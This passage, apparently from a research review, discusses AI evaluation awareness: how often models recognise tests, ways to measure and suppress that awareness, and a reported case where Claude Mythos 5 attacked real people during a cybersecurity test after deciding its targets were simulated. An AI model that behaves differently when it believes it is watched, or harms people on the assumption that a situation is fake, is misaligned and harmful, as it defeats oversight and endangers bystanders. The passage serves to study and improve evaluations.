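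Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is much less evidence about that. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where awareness of being tested shaped a choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company hardly estimates whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. On a much smaller scale, Kaplan found no less drift on the questions most recognisable as tests than on the others.

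A team can estimate how much a model's recognition of tests affects the results by writing each test in two forms, one obviously artificial and one modelled on real requests, and comparing the failure rates. If the team has the model's weights, it can also weaken the activations that represent being tested. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently during tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it did with real users. The comparison doesn't help if the model still recognises the more realistic version as a test, nor does adjusting the activations if it misses part of the signal.

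A model that suspects a situation is simulated can also behave worse, because it may assume that nobody will be hurt. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
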